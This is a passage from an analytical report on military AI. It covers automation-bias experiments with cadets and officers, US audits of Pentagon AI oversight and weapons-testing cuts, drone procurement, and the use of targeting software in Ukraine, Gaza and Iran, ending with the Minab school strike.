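The cadets were clearly harder to mislead than the young people in the 2022 survey, but their training may not be the reason, because they were also much better at the task. The public averaged 52 percent during practice, when guessing between the two possible answers would give 50 percent. A person who can't tell the aircraft apart has little evidence to weigh against the computer's advice, so following it is hardly a bias. Some of the public may also have clicked through the survey without paying attention, which would help explain why the description of the adviser made no difference to them.

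In the nine-country survey, more skilled people switched less often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time, and those with perfect scores switched 18 percent of the time. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a similar pattern in education. When an AI gave wrong answers without explanation, experienced tutors also answered wrongly 66 percent of the time, compared with 75.5 percent for members of the public. The tutors' advantage may have come simply from knowing their job.

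Kahn and colleagues adjust for practice scores and still find the gap, but the adjustment removes only part of the difference in skill because five rounds are a poor measure of it. Someone who is guessing will get at least four of the five right 19 percent of the time, and someone who can identify three out of four aircraft will get three or fewer right 37 percent of the time.

The groups also differed in other ways:

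- **Selection.** West Point chooses its students, and 59 percent of the cadets had studied science or engineering, compared with 36 percent of the public sample. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.
- **Country.** The cadets were at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The adjusted analysis does not include country.
- **Time.** The surveys were three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognizing aircraft did not change in that time and that the average person still knows little about AI. But they accept that some of the cadets' greater knowledge of AI reflects those years, in which many students first saw a chatbot make things up.

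The results also offer little evidence that West Point's teaching about AI caused the difference. If it had, people with a stronger background in AI would probably have been misled less often, but in the adjusted analysis, neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who followed wrong advice. General military training could still have helped, for example by teaching cadets to concentrate under time pressure, but the study did not measure this. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training was the cause.

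In 2023 Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect soldiers to differ from the public on this task, which was part of their case for surveying the public. The cadets did differ from the public, so results from public surveys may not apply to militaries.

### Other experiments with soldiers and officers

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment, conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, in which Israeli military personnel decided whether to approve air strikes. They approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from decision-support software, especially if many civilians might die. The researchers found no automation bias. The study's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), adds that 2,015 people took part in two experiments using a close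 replica of a real targeting system.

This military sample is much larger than West Point's, and the decision is closer to a real one. But the lower approval rate for the computer's targets may not be a mistake. It counts as algorithm aversion in the strict sense only if the rejected strikes were right, and the reported results compare approval by source of advice, not by whether the strikes were right. The West Point cadets treated human and AI advisers almost alike, so distrust of machines may depend on what is at stake.

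The gap between human and computer advice disappeared when the Israeli participants got more detailed information about each target. This may favor software that explains its advice, but explanations can also make bad advice more persuasive. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants used an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Some saw only its overall advice, while others also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of data. The fuller display raised the share of correct advice people followed from 67.8 to 77.4 percent, but cut the share of wrong advice they rejected from 43.8 to 35.4 percent.

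People did better overall with the fuller display because most of the advice was right. If they behaved the same way with a less reliable AI, the display would do more harm than good when the AI's accuracy was below about 47 percent. An enemy who learned to deceive the system could push accuracy below that level. Even with a reliable AI, a military might reject the fuller display if following one wrong recommendation could kill a friendly pilot.

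In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets in Australia short films that simulated the view through the sight of a remotely controlled gun. The cadets had to shoot anyone who showed hostile intent and hold fire otherwise. Some films had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on the cadets' decisions.

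The cadets could usually see whether a person held a rifle or a camera, and the researchers had warned them that labels might be wrong. The warning may have protected them from incorrect labels and may also have led them to ignore correct ones. Because every cadet heard the warning, the experiment cannot isolate its effect. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of the labels.

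Studies of more senior officers have mostly asked them about trust rather than observed them using a system. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in hypothetical AI systems. On a scale from zero to one, trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was also higher when people kept some control and when international rules governed the technology. These preferences are reasonable, but officers who say they would distrust an imprecise system may still follow one when they are tired and short of time.

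### Trials that assign training

These experiments randomly varied the advice or the imaginary system, but none randomly assigned participants to military training. They can therefore show how people respond to an adviser, but not how training affects them. No trial appears to have randomized military training in the use of automated advice, though an unpublished or little-known one may exist.

Two experiments come somewhat closer to testing the effect of training. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had people look for underwater mines in sonar images with help from an automated system. They told only one of two groups that the system's false alarm rate had changed. This tests the effect of telling people one fact about a machine, which is only a small part of training.

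*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) compared people who did an AI literacy exercise with a control group. The exercise group scored higher on AI literacy overall (55.2 against 51.4), but not significantly higher on the questions about recognizing and resisting persuasion by AI, the study's main interest. A military that judged similar training only by students' general knowledge of AI could overestimate its usefulness.

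A direct trial would be fairly easy to run. An army could randomly assign half of its new operators to take a course with an aid that often failed, test everyone on the same aid, and then give the other half the course. If the course cut the rate at which wrong advice misled people from 18 to 9 percent, roughly the gap between the public and the cadets, the trial would need about 220 independent decisions on wrong advice in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. It would need somewhat more if each operator made several decisions, because one person's answers tend to be alike. Testing the operators again six months later would show whether the effect lasted.

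### From a picture to a crew under attack

Even a good trial of this kind would leave out much of what a Patriot crew faced. The West Point study measured automation bias only in the rounds in which participants could check the advice themselves. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds, in which one identifying feature was completely hidden, because nobody could have known whether the advice was right. The crew that shot down the Tornado was in something like a harder round, with so little other information that it could not have identified the aircraft even with a healthy distrust of the computer.

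The advice in the picture task was also wrong about half of the time, whereas an operator may see a real system give hundreds of right answers before a wrong one. A long run of right answers probably makes automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets' low error rate may therefore understate how often they would err after months with a reliable machine.

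The picture task also left out the opposite failure, in which the computer gives no warning and the operator does nothing. Participants worked alone, so nobody could correct their mistakes or, as on the Vincennes, repeat them. They were not on a long watch either. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* found that people looking for undersea threats became more confident in their false alarms when tired. The automatic cues did not improve detection when people were alert, but performance with the cues did not decline with fatigue.

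The use of autonomous weapons resembles these experiments even less. Participants in the picture task always made the final choice after seeing the advice, while the crew of a loitering munition makes its choice before the weapon has found a target. A useful experiment would test whether training helps crews recognize places where they should not launch the weapon.

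## Procurement, staffing and testing records in the United States

Experiments can show whether training changes how people use a machine, but finding out whether a military pays for that training requires budgets, staffing tables and test schedules. American auditors have gathered many such records on military AI since 2023. None of these records cover accidents, so they cannot show that a well-staffed office prevents any. Their advantage is that the auditors measured capacity before anyone knew which weapons would fail.

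### Empty posts and an idle council

The Pentagon calls its approach to safe and trustworthy AI "Responsible AI". It adopted ethical principles in 2020, set out six tenets in 2021 and listed 64 lines of effort in a 2022 plan. A small Responsible AI Division in the office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) leads the work, but the services and agencies have to carry out much of it. GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed their progress in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026.

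*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division had filled three of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026 and that 29 of the 64 efforts were still incomplete in April. A council meant to coordinate the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that other tasks, including guidance on generative AI, had got in the way.

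Officials in four parts of the department said the council could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the audit. The Air Force, for example, had trouble finding out what others were doing while it was setting up its own oversight of AI. The council is meeting again but still has no charter, and GAO warned that it could lapse a second time.

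CDAO officials said they were unlikely to fill the seven vacancies while the office was restructuring, so the empty posts reflect a decision as well as any difficulty in finding qualified people. The Pentagon had moved the office down a level in August 2025, from the deputy secretary of defense to an under secretary. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy that called for an "AI first" force and for models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Because the vacancies reflect both leaders' priorities and organizational capacity, they can't be used to assess either one separately.

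The vacancies also have only an indirect bearing on battlefield use. The division writes guidance and builds tools, but it does not train drone crews, and under Directive 3000.09 more senior officials decide whether to approve autonomous weapons. The department's 378 reported AI projects include chatbots as well as target recognition.

Between June and August 2025, GAO surveyed 10 parts of the department about one AI project each. Six respondents said their offices had identified risks in operational use, and four said they had not. Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Seven expected the system's output to be monitored continuously after deployment, and three did not know whether it would be monitored at all.

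Those three answers matter most for safety. Software that recognizes vehicles can become less accurate when an enemy changes its camouflage, and without monitoring, the first sign of the problem might be an attack on the wrong vehicle. The answers from the four offices that had identified no risks are harder to interpret, because their projects may have been harmless or nobody may have looked for risks.

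GAO cautioned that ten projects out of at least 378 cannot represent the department. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the ten were at an early stage and that the tenets come from a memo, which does not have the force of a department instruction (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The survey ran almost entirely during the months when the council was not meeting, so it may show the department at a low point. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing problem, but NPR reported that it had done neither by October 22.

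### Counting the workforce and recording lessons

The Pentagon's trouble with AI staff goes beyond one division. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs required AI skills. The department had described the relevant types of work but had not assigned anyone to label the jobs in its personnel systems. Without this information, it could not determine how many testers it lacked.

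GAO recommended that the Pentagon make someone responsible for finishing the count, set a timeline for it, and bring its personnel plan into line with its strategy. By September 2025 the department had partly carried out the third recommendation but neither of the first two. It had promised to label the jobs by September 2026 and to finish identifying the workforce by March 2027, but said it needed more money. Bot Mutiny reports that GAO still listed earlier workforce recommendations as open in May 2026. In October GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations.

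A shortage of experts also affects what the military buys. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) covers 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies. Four belonged to the Pentagon: Maven; the chatbot NIPRGPT; the Army's Linchpin project, which provides shared AI infrastructure and testing services; and Cyclops, which helps a new Army combat vehicle find targets. Officials at every agency GAO interviewed said they had trouble getting access to technical experts, writing requirements, and deciding how to test AI before and after signing a contract.

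Officials told GAO that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. They then found that they could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliveries, because the contracts lacked clear requirements. Maven's managers have since added performance measures, given several vendors small contracts to try out their software before committing to larger ones, and put engineers, testers and product managers on the same teams.

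Maven started fast and improved along the way, which is a fair point in favor of speed. But analysts can reject Maven's bad suggestions, whereas if a military bought an autonomous weapon on equally vague terms, no one could reject its bad decisions after launch.

None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it learned from buying AI, because their policies did not require it. In one of GAO's civilian examples, staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) found that software for assessing storm damage in aerial images did not reliably distinguish types of dwelling. They also expected it to perform worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They shared their input with the vendor but kept no record of it for other FEMA staff, and the agency renewed the vendor's contract for a year. Target-recognition software can have the same weakness, and an army might use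 a model trained on desert images in a forest without knowing that an earlier buyer had found the problem.

The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation that it collect such lessons, but its record on similar promises is poor. The 2022 plan called for a toolkit with standard contract language on testing and monitoring, but the department was still developing the toolkit in September 2025.

These findings fit Jeffrey Ding's view that flaws in a contract can lead to accidents, but they do not test it, because GAO did not compare accident records under well-written and badly written contracts. GAO also chose the 13 purchases for variety, not at random.

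### What the testing office does

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, or DOT&E, is the Pentagon's independent check on whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. The military services run the trials, while DOT&E approves the test plans for programs on its oversight list, observes the trials and reports the results to the secretary of defense and Congress. It cannot cancel a weapon, but a major program normally has to complete operational testing before full production.

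POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* distinguishes operational testing, which assesses whether a weapon will be useful in combat, from checking whether it meets its technical specifications. A drone might fly as far as its contract requires on a calm day and still lose its way when an enemy jams it. Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, in 1983 after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests.

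Having an office like DOT&E does not guarantee safe weapons. DOT&E already existed when the V-22 Osprey program skipped most of its tests of a dangerous airflow condition, and when the Army failed to act fully on test results showing that the Patriot misclassified aircraft. The office's size affects the chance of finding a fault, but fixing it depends on the service that owns the weapon.

### How large was the cut?

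On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered cuts to the office. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. The office would keep 30 civilian and 15 military posts. It would lose all contractor staff within a week, though it could ask for some back after 60 days. Hegseth put the savings at more than $300 million a year.

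Critics often describe the order as cutting staff by 74 percent and the budget by almost 80 percent. An August 2026 letter to Hegseth from Elizabeth Warren and other members of Congress (Senator Warren's office, 2026) gives both figures and cites the memorandum and a USNI News report. The memorandum contains neither percentage, nor the earlier staff total or budget needed to calculate them. The size of the staff cut depends on who is counted.

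| Who is counted | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts, by GAO's published table | 89 | 30 | 66% |
| Authorized civilian posts, by the figures in the congressional letter | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Civilians on staff, by Military Times | 82 | 30 | 63% |
| Civilians and military personnel, by Military Times | 94 | 45 | 52% |

The first row adds up the figures for each branch of the office in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a June audit of the reorganization. The letter attributes its figure of 126 to the same audit, and it is unclear why this differs from the sum in the first row. The last two rows use the staff numbers in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), where a defense official called the cut "more than 50%". None of these counts gives exactly 74 percent, though the letter's figures come close.

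Including contractors makes the cut look larger. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of the office, put the loss of manpower at 80 percent and spoke of perhaps 250 testers. The promised savings suggest he was right to include contractors. Even if each civilian post had cost $250,000 a year, cutting 59 to 96 posts would save only $15 million to $24 million a year. If the Pentagon saves $300 million, nearly all of it must come from contractors and other spending.

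The budget figure is harder to check. A saving of $300 million would be 80 percent of the office's budget if that budget was about $375 million. But the letter's signatories said that the Pentagon had not produced an analysis to support the reorganization, and they asked who had calculated the savings.

The office has since regained some of its civilian posts. By January 2026 it had 45 authorized, half as many as before the order, according to GAO's table. The branch for space and strategic weapons had fallen from 14 posts to three and then risen to nine, while the branch for land warfare had fallen from 19 to four and recovered only to five.

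### What the cut did to testing

The office also reduced its workload, cutting its oversight list from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. By GAO's numbers, it had about three programs per civilian post before the order, nearly six just after it, and just under four by January 2026. This ratio is a rough measure, since some programs need much more attention than others, but it suggests that shortening the list did not fully make up for the lost staff.

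Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, or programs in fields they did not know well, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. Ending the contracts also cut them off from a central store of test data for about two months. Their warning about faults is the opinion of people who had just lost many of their colleagues, and GAO did not identify a weapon that had failed as a result. But GAO itself concluded that the office's capacity had fallen, though it also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

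Many newer systems were outside the office's oversight even before the cuts. The "middle tier" of acquisition is a faster route for weapons that a service expects to prototype or field within about five years. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts were on the oversight list, according to the congressional letter. Staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests. They did not say this had happened, but the services have an obvious incentive, and a fast-moving drone program is a natural candidate.

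By July 31, 2026, the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to Senator Warren's office. The Pentagon says cutting the testing office will save money, while critics warn of costly mistakes (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The loss of the reports is a problem for anyone trying to predict accidents, separate from the loss of staff, because the reports were among the few public records of faults that testers had found before a weapon was in wide use.

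Analysts could use the cuts to test whether oversight prevents accidents. They could compare accidents per flight hour or per launch over the next decade between the programs that left the list and those that stayed. The comparison could be biased, because the office may have dropped the programs it considered least risky. Matching programs of similar size and type would help, as would recording the expected result in advance.

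### From Replicator to Drone Dominance

While the Pentagon was cutting the staff who oversee tests, it was also trying to buy autonomous systems much faster. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The systems were meant to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. By the end of the 24 months, in August 2025, the military had received hundreds of systems and had no new doctrine for using them.

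The shortage of systems is evidence that the Pentagon has trouble adopting such technology quickly. The lack of doctrine affects safety more directly. If a unit receives 20 uncrewed boats and a technical manual, its officers still have to decide how far apart the boats should travel, who may stop them and what the boats should do if they lose contact near a friendly ship. Good officers may work this out on their own, as carrier crews did when the first jets arrived, but those crews had many accidents while they learned.

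Two tests of uncrewed boats in 2025 led to accidents. Reuters reported that August that one boat had stalled during a Navy test off California, and that a second boat, from another company, had then run into it and vaulted over its deck. In a separate test some weeks earlier, an uncrewed boat had suddenly sped up while under tow, capsizing the support boat that was towing it and throwing the captain into the water. The captain was rescued. A person familiar with the tests told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers.

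If that account is right, several theories fit. Perrow would notice that separately built parts had interacted in a way nobody intended, and Ding would ask whether the people running the boats had helped design the software. The towing accident comes close to loss of control. There is no public count of the hours the boats ran without trouble, so an accident rate cannot be calculated. Both accidents also happened in trials, which are meant to find such faults before a boat carries explosives, so they do not prove that the Navy tests badly.

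The Pentagon responded to its slow progress by loosening controls on small drones. In a July 2025 memorandum on "drone dominance", Hegseth told the services to treat them more like ammunition than like aircraft and let colonels and Navy captains approve purchases. That December the Pentagon set out a Drone Dominance program worth about $1 billion, with four rounds of buying. The first would buy 30,000 one-way attack drones at about $5,000 each, and later rounds would buy more at lower prices. Before each round, military operators would fly the competing companies' drones in a contest called the Gauntlet, and the results would help decide which companies got orders.

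Most drones of this kind are not autonomous weapons, but the program gives large numbers of armed drones to units that have never had them, so it will strain the training and supply systems that autonomous weapons will also depend on. Treating drones as ammunition also hinders safety research. Nobody investigates the loss of each grenade, and a service that treats drones the same way may not record where the failed ones came down.

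The Gauntlet is an improvement on relying on sellers' descriptions, because ordinary operators try the weapons before the government commits to a large order. A contest like this rewards drones that reach their targets. It would measure safety better if the judges also counted drones that strayed outside the range, armed too early or kept flying after the operator told them to stop.

### A new command

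On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, the planned headquarters for the military's drone efforts. The project to create it is named after the Battle of Agincourt. Its leaders are Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who had worked on uncrewed systems. They report directly to Hegseth.

They have until October 2027 to bring the command into initial operation. Vincent reports that the two men intend to discuss its legal powers with Congress by the end of 2026 and to send President Trump a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027. They wrote that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

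A single command could improve organizational capacity by writing doctrine for all the services, giving drone specialists a career path, and making sure the Army learns of faults that the Marines find. It might solve problems like the missing doctrine under Replicator and the unrecorded lessons described in GAO's audits.

West and Strasiser, however, describe the command's published mission as rapidly building uncrewed systems cheap enough to win "the cost exchange", meaning that the enemy spends more on stopping a drone than the United States spends on sending it. The near-term milestones that Vincent lists cover guidance to the force, robotics careers, legal powers and the commander, but not testing. This omission may mean little, because a one-page memorandum can't cover everything. A better sign will be whether the command gets its own testers, and whether they can report bad results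 to someone other than the officers responsible for building systems quickly.

### The case for speed

Supporters of faster fielding argue, usually without dismissing accidents, that delay also kills people and that nobody investigates those deaths. When a soldier dies because a drone detector was still waiting for approval, no accident board meets and nobody reprimands the official who held it up. An institution blamed only for accidents will tend to test for too long. Hegseth put the argument in terms of national survival in a January 2026 speech, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

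Supporters of faster approval also argue that old procedures do not suit software. Officials from the Army's Project Linchpin told GAO that developing a system for five years and then maintaining it does not match how AI works. A weapon that passes a three-year test program may face an enemy that changed its jammers two years earlier. On this view, the best way to test a cheap drone is to use it. Crews find out within days what fails, the maker sends a correction, and losing a few drones costs less than a formal trial. Supporters most often cite Ukraine's fast approvals as an example.

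Fielding a weapon before a proper trial is justified when waiting would lead to more deaths than the trial would prevent. Suppose a new defence against drones would save two soldiers a month, and a proper trial would take three months. Six soldiers would die during the trial whom the defence could have saved. If there is a 10 percent chance of a hidden flaw that would kill 20 people, and the trial would find it half the time, the trial would save one life on average. In this case, the military should field the defence at once and test it while it is in use.

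In peacetime, the three-month delay leads to battlefield deaths only if a war starts before the weapon is ready. A flaw that would kill 20 people in a small force might kill hundreds if the military had bought 30,000 identical weapons. Fielding weapons quickly is therefore easiest to justify for a small batch of defensive weapons in a war already under way, and hardest for a huge peacetime order of weapons that pick their own targets.

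Testing in use also misses mistaken attacks that the crew does not see. American units do not launch thousands of small drones at an enemy every day, as Ukrainian units do, so their testing in use happens mostly in exercises. How realistic an exercise is depends on the people who plan it, so the experts whom the Pentagon let go would still be useful.

### Testing faster, and testing before the contract

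Steckler accepts much of the case for speed but wants to modernize testing rather than remove it, partly because troops will not adopt weapons they do not trust. The claim about trust is plausible, since a platoon that has seen a drone turn back toward its own position will probably not use the next one.

According to the congressional letter, GAO found in December 2025 that the Pentagon's policies for its main ways of buying weapons largely left out good practices such as involving testers early. By August 2026 the department had not acted on any of the 13 recommendations. Early involvement should appeal to both camps, because faults are cheapest to fix at the design stage. But it requires more testers per program, which is hard to reconcile with the cuts of May 2025.

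Another proposal is to certify a weapon before the government awards the main contract, while the military has more bargaining power. A company will fix a fault to win the order, but once the military has spent its money, it may decide to live with the problem, as the Army did with the early Patriot interface. White House guidance from April 2025 already tells agencies to test AI products before they buy, using data that resemble real conditions and that the vendor has not seen. That guidance exempts national security systems, which include weapons, so the Pentagon would have to choose to adopt the practice for them. Maven's small trial contracts and the Gauntlet are steps toward testing before purchase.

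Cheap drones make this kind of certification affordable. If a type of drone makes 300 independent test flights without attacking a wrong target, the buyer can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate in those conditions is below 1 percent. At $5,000 a drone, the flights would use up $1.5 million worth of drones, or 1 percent of the cost of the first 30,000. Showing a rate below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 flights and $15 million. Crews could reuse many of the drones by flying them without warheads, but staff and test ranges would add to the cost.

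Such a certificate would cover only the conditions of the test. Three hundred flights over the same desert in the same week provide little evidence of how the software would perform over a town in the rain, or against an enemy trying to fool it. Small companies might also struggle to pay for trials before they have a contract, which could leave the market to a few large ones unless the government covered the cost.

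Software updates are a bigger difficulty because a drone maker may release one every few weeks. Directive 3000.09 calls for new tests after changes, but repeating 300 flights every time would cancel out much of the benefit of quick corrections. A sensible compromise would be to test most updates with simulation and a short set of flights, and to repeat the full trial only when a change affects how the weapon finds its targets or stops an attack. Someone independent of the maker would have to decide which updates need the full trial, for hundreds of products at a time.

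## Wartime use in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Ukraine has tested its drones largely by using them in combat, as supporters of faster fielding recommend. Israel and the United States have used software to propose targets faster than their staffs could before. War strains an organization in ways that no audit or experiment can reproduce. But people directed nearly all the weapons in these three wars, so the wars provide more evidence about how militaries approve and check targets than about weapons that choose targets by themselves.

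### Ukraine's fast approvals

Ukraine has reportedly cut the time it takes to approve a new drone from one or two years to as little as two weeks and trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, though both figures are unconfirmed. They also measure effort rather than safety. The number of pilots trained, for example, doesn't show what each pilot learned or how often new pilots hit their own side.

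Ukrainian units report problems directly to drone makers, who then change the design. Expensive American drones did badly when they first reached Ukraine, and Steckler attributes the later success of some American firms to developing and testing their products on the battlefield. Many crews now steer drones through a fiber-optic cable, which jammers cannot block. Some units lowered the resolution of the video their drones send back to make the drones harder to detect. That change probably saves drones, but the blurrier picture may make it harder for pilots to tell soldiers from civilians.

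Ukrainian crews also interfere with one another. Two pilots on the same radio frequency can drown out each other's signals, and a jammer switched on against Russian drones can cut the link to a Ukrainian one. If that drone then falls on friendly troops, the event is both an accident and a loss of control. Approving each drone separately would not expose this problem, because it appears only when many units fly and jam in the same place. Someone has to assign frequencies and warn neighboring units, which is ordinary staff work.

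Ukraine has some forms of organizational capacity. It involves operators in design, as Ding recommends, and typical users test its weapons in realistic conditions every day. It lacks slower forms of capacity, such as long testing before a weapon enters service and public records of failures. Its system should be good at fixing faults that pilots can see and want fixed, but not at revealing mistaken attacks that nobody notices.

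### From piloted drones to self-targeting ones

Some Ukrainian drones already perform part of their mission autonomously. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells an AI guidance module for $300. Steckler cites a CSIS estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, although the strikes remain imprecise. Fewer stray drones should mean fewer accidents, but a drone that reaches the target area may still hit the wrong thing.

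With these modules, the pilot picks the target and the drone continues toward it even if it loses its link. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers its last 500 meters in 18 seconds, during which the pilot may be unable to call off the attack if a civilian walks into view. A weapon that searches for its own targets could be out of contact for hours and attack a target that nobody has looked at.

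Ukraine's quick feedback would work poorly for such a weapon, because no pilot's video would show its mistakes. Both armies also use inflatable and plywood decoys, which a pilot may learn to recognize before anyone retrains the software. Laboratory results would be a poor substitute, because the best object-recognition models that can run on a drone's small computer perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in August 2025 that AI was in use almost everywhere but that "it can make mistakes".

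But Ukraine has more flights on which to test targeting software than any peacetime military could. It could let the software choose targets on ordinary missions without letting it attack, while pilots recorded whether they agreed. If a tenth of its roughly 9,000 daily drones did this, Ukraine would collect 3,000 trials in less than four days. If none of the choices were wrong, that would be enough to show an error rate below 0.1 percent in those conditions. The result would apply to the front line, where there are few civilians, but not to a city.

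### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

After the Hamas attack of October 2023, the Israeli military used two decision-support systems in Gaza, neither of which can fire a weapon. Gospel recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender rates people by how likely they are to be militants.

Accounts differ on how carefully people checked the output of Lavender, an Israeli military intelligence system. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, after interviewing six intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm it was a man. The military replied that it did not use AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

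Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that people had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted as part of its rules of engagement. They say this in a footnote without arguing it in detail, so the question remains open. The accounts may also conflict less than they seem to. An officer could have spent 20 seconds on a final approval after others had worked on the target for much longer, and practice may have varied between units.

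The confidence threshold can matter more than the skill of anyone using the software. Suppose a program scores each person from 0 to 100. With a threshold of 90, it marks 1,000 people as militants, of whom 50 are not. With a threshold of 70, it marks 4,000, of whom 600 are not. A commander who lowers the threshold from 90 to 70 multiplies the number of people wrongly marked by 12, even with the same program and analysts.

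The Israeli reporting supports the view that this was policy. According to +972, the military authorized wide use of Lavender after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found it was right about 90 percent of the time. If that is correct, the testing worked, since commanders learned the error rate and accepted it. The officers also said they were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on one junior militant. Better training in identifying militants would not have saved those civilians, because planners already expected them to die.

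A shortage of staff does not explain a 20-second check either. Giving each of 37,000 names ten minutes would take about 6,200 hours, or 39 eight-hour days for 20 analysts. The Israeli military could easily have assigned that many analysts, though ten minutes may still be too little to establish who someone is.

Civilian deaths that a planner expected and approved are not accidents. They are misuse if the limits on such deaths broke the law of war, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Israel denies breaking that law. An attack on a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked is closer to an accident, since the military meant to hit a militant, but "accident" is a poor description when commanders had accepted that one name in ten would be wrong.

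The war in Gaza makes it hard to argue that organizational capacity alone predicts civilian harm. Israel's military has skilled intelligence staff and builds its own software, so it would score well on many measures of capacity. A capable organization may carry out a permissive policy faster. Capacity would still help explain mistakes that went beyond what the policy allowed, such as attacking a house after the target had left, but public evidence does not separate deaths caused by such mistakes from deaths that commanders accepted.

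### How many targets Maven could process

In the war with Iran, the United States used the Maven Smart System to turn satellite images and other intelligence into proposed targets. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that software that recognizes objects in images raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised it to 5,000, according to the same official.

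These figures are for targets processed, not struck. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 342 a day, which is roughly 7 percent of what Maven could reportedly process. Staff presumably rejected some of the rest and kept others for later, and Maven may not have run at full capacity every day.

The table shows how much work it would take to give each target ten minutes of one person's attention.

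| Targets per day | Staff hours per day | People on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 processed | 17 | 2 |
| 1,000 processed | 167 | 21 |
| 5,000 processed | 833 | 104 |
| 342 struck | 57 | 7 |

If only a few people review everything Maven processes, they can do little more than click through it. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, an Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had over 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If those 20 people did nothing but review targets on eight-hour shifts, they would have less than two minutes per target to review 5,000 a day, but 28 minutes per target to review only the 342 that American forces struck on an average day.

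The United States could therefore have properly reviewed every target it attacked. Even at two hours per target, this would have required only about 86 people. Some days were busier than average, but planners can review buildings before a war starts, and the United States and Israel chose when to start this one. More time also helps only if reviewers check the record against other sources, as the three-week review before the Belgrade embassy strike showed.

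### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher, including Iranian state media's figures of 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report on the inquiry carried by Egypt Independent.

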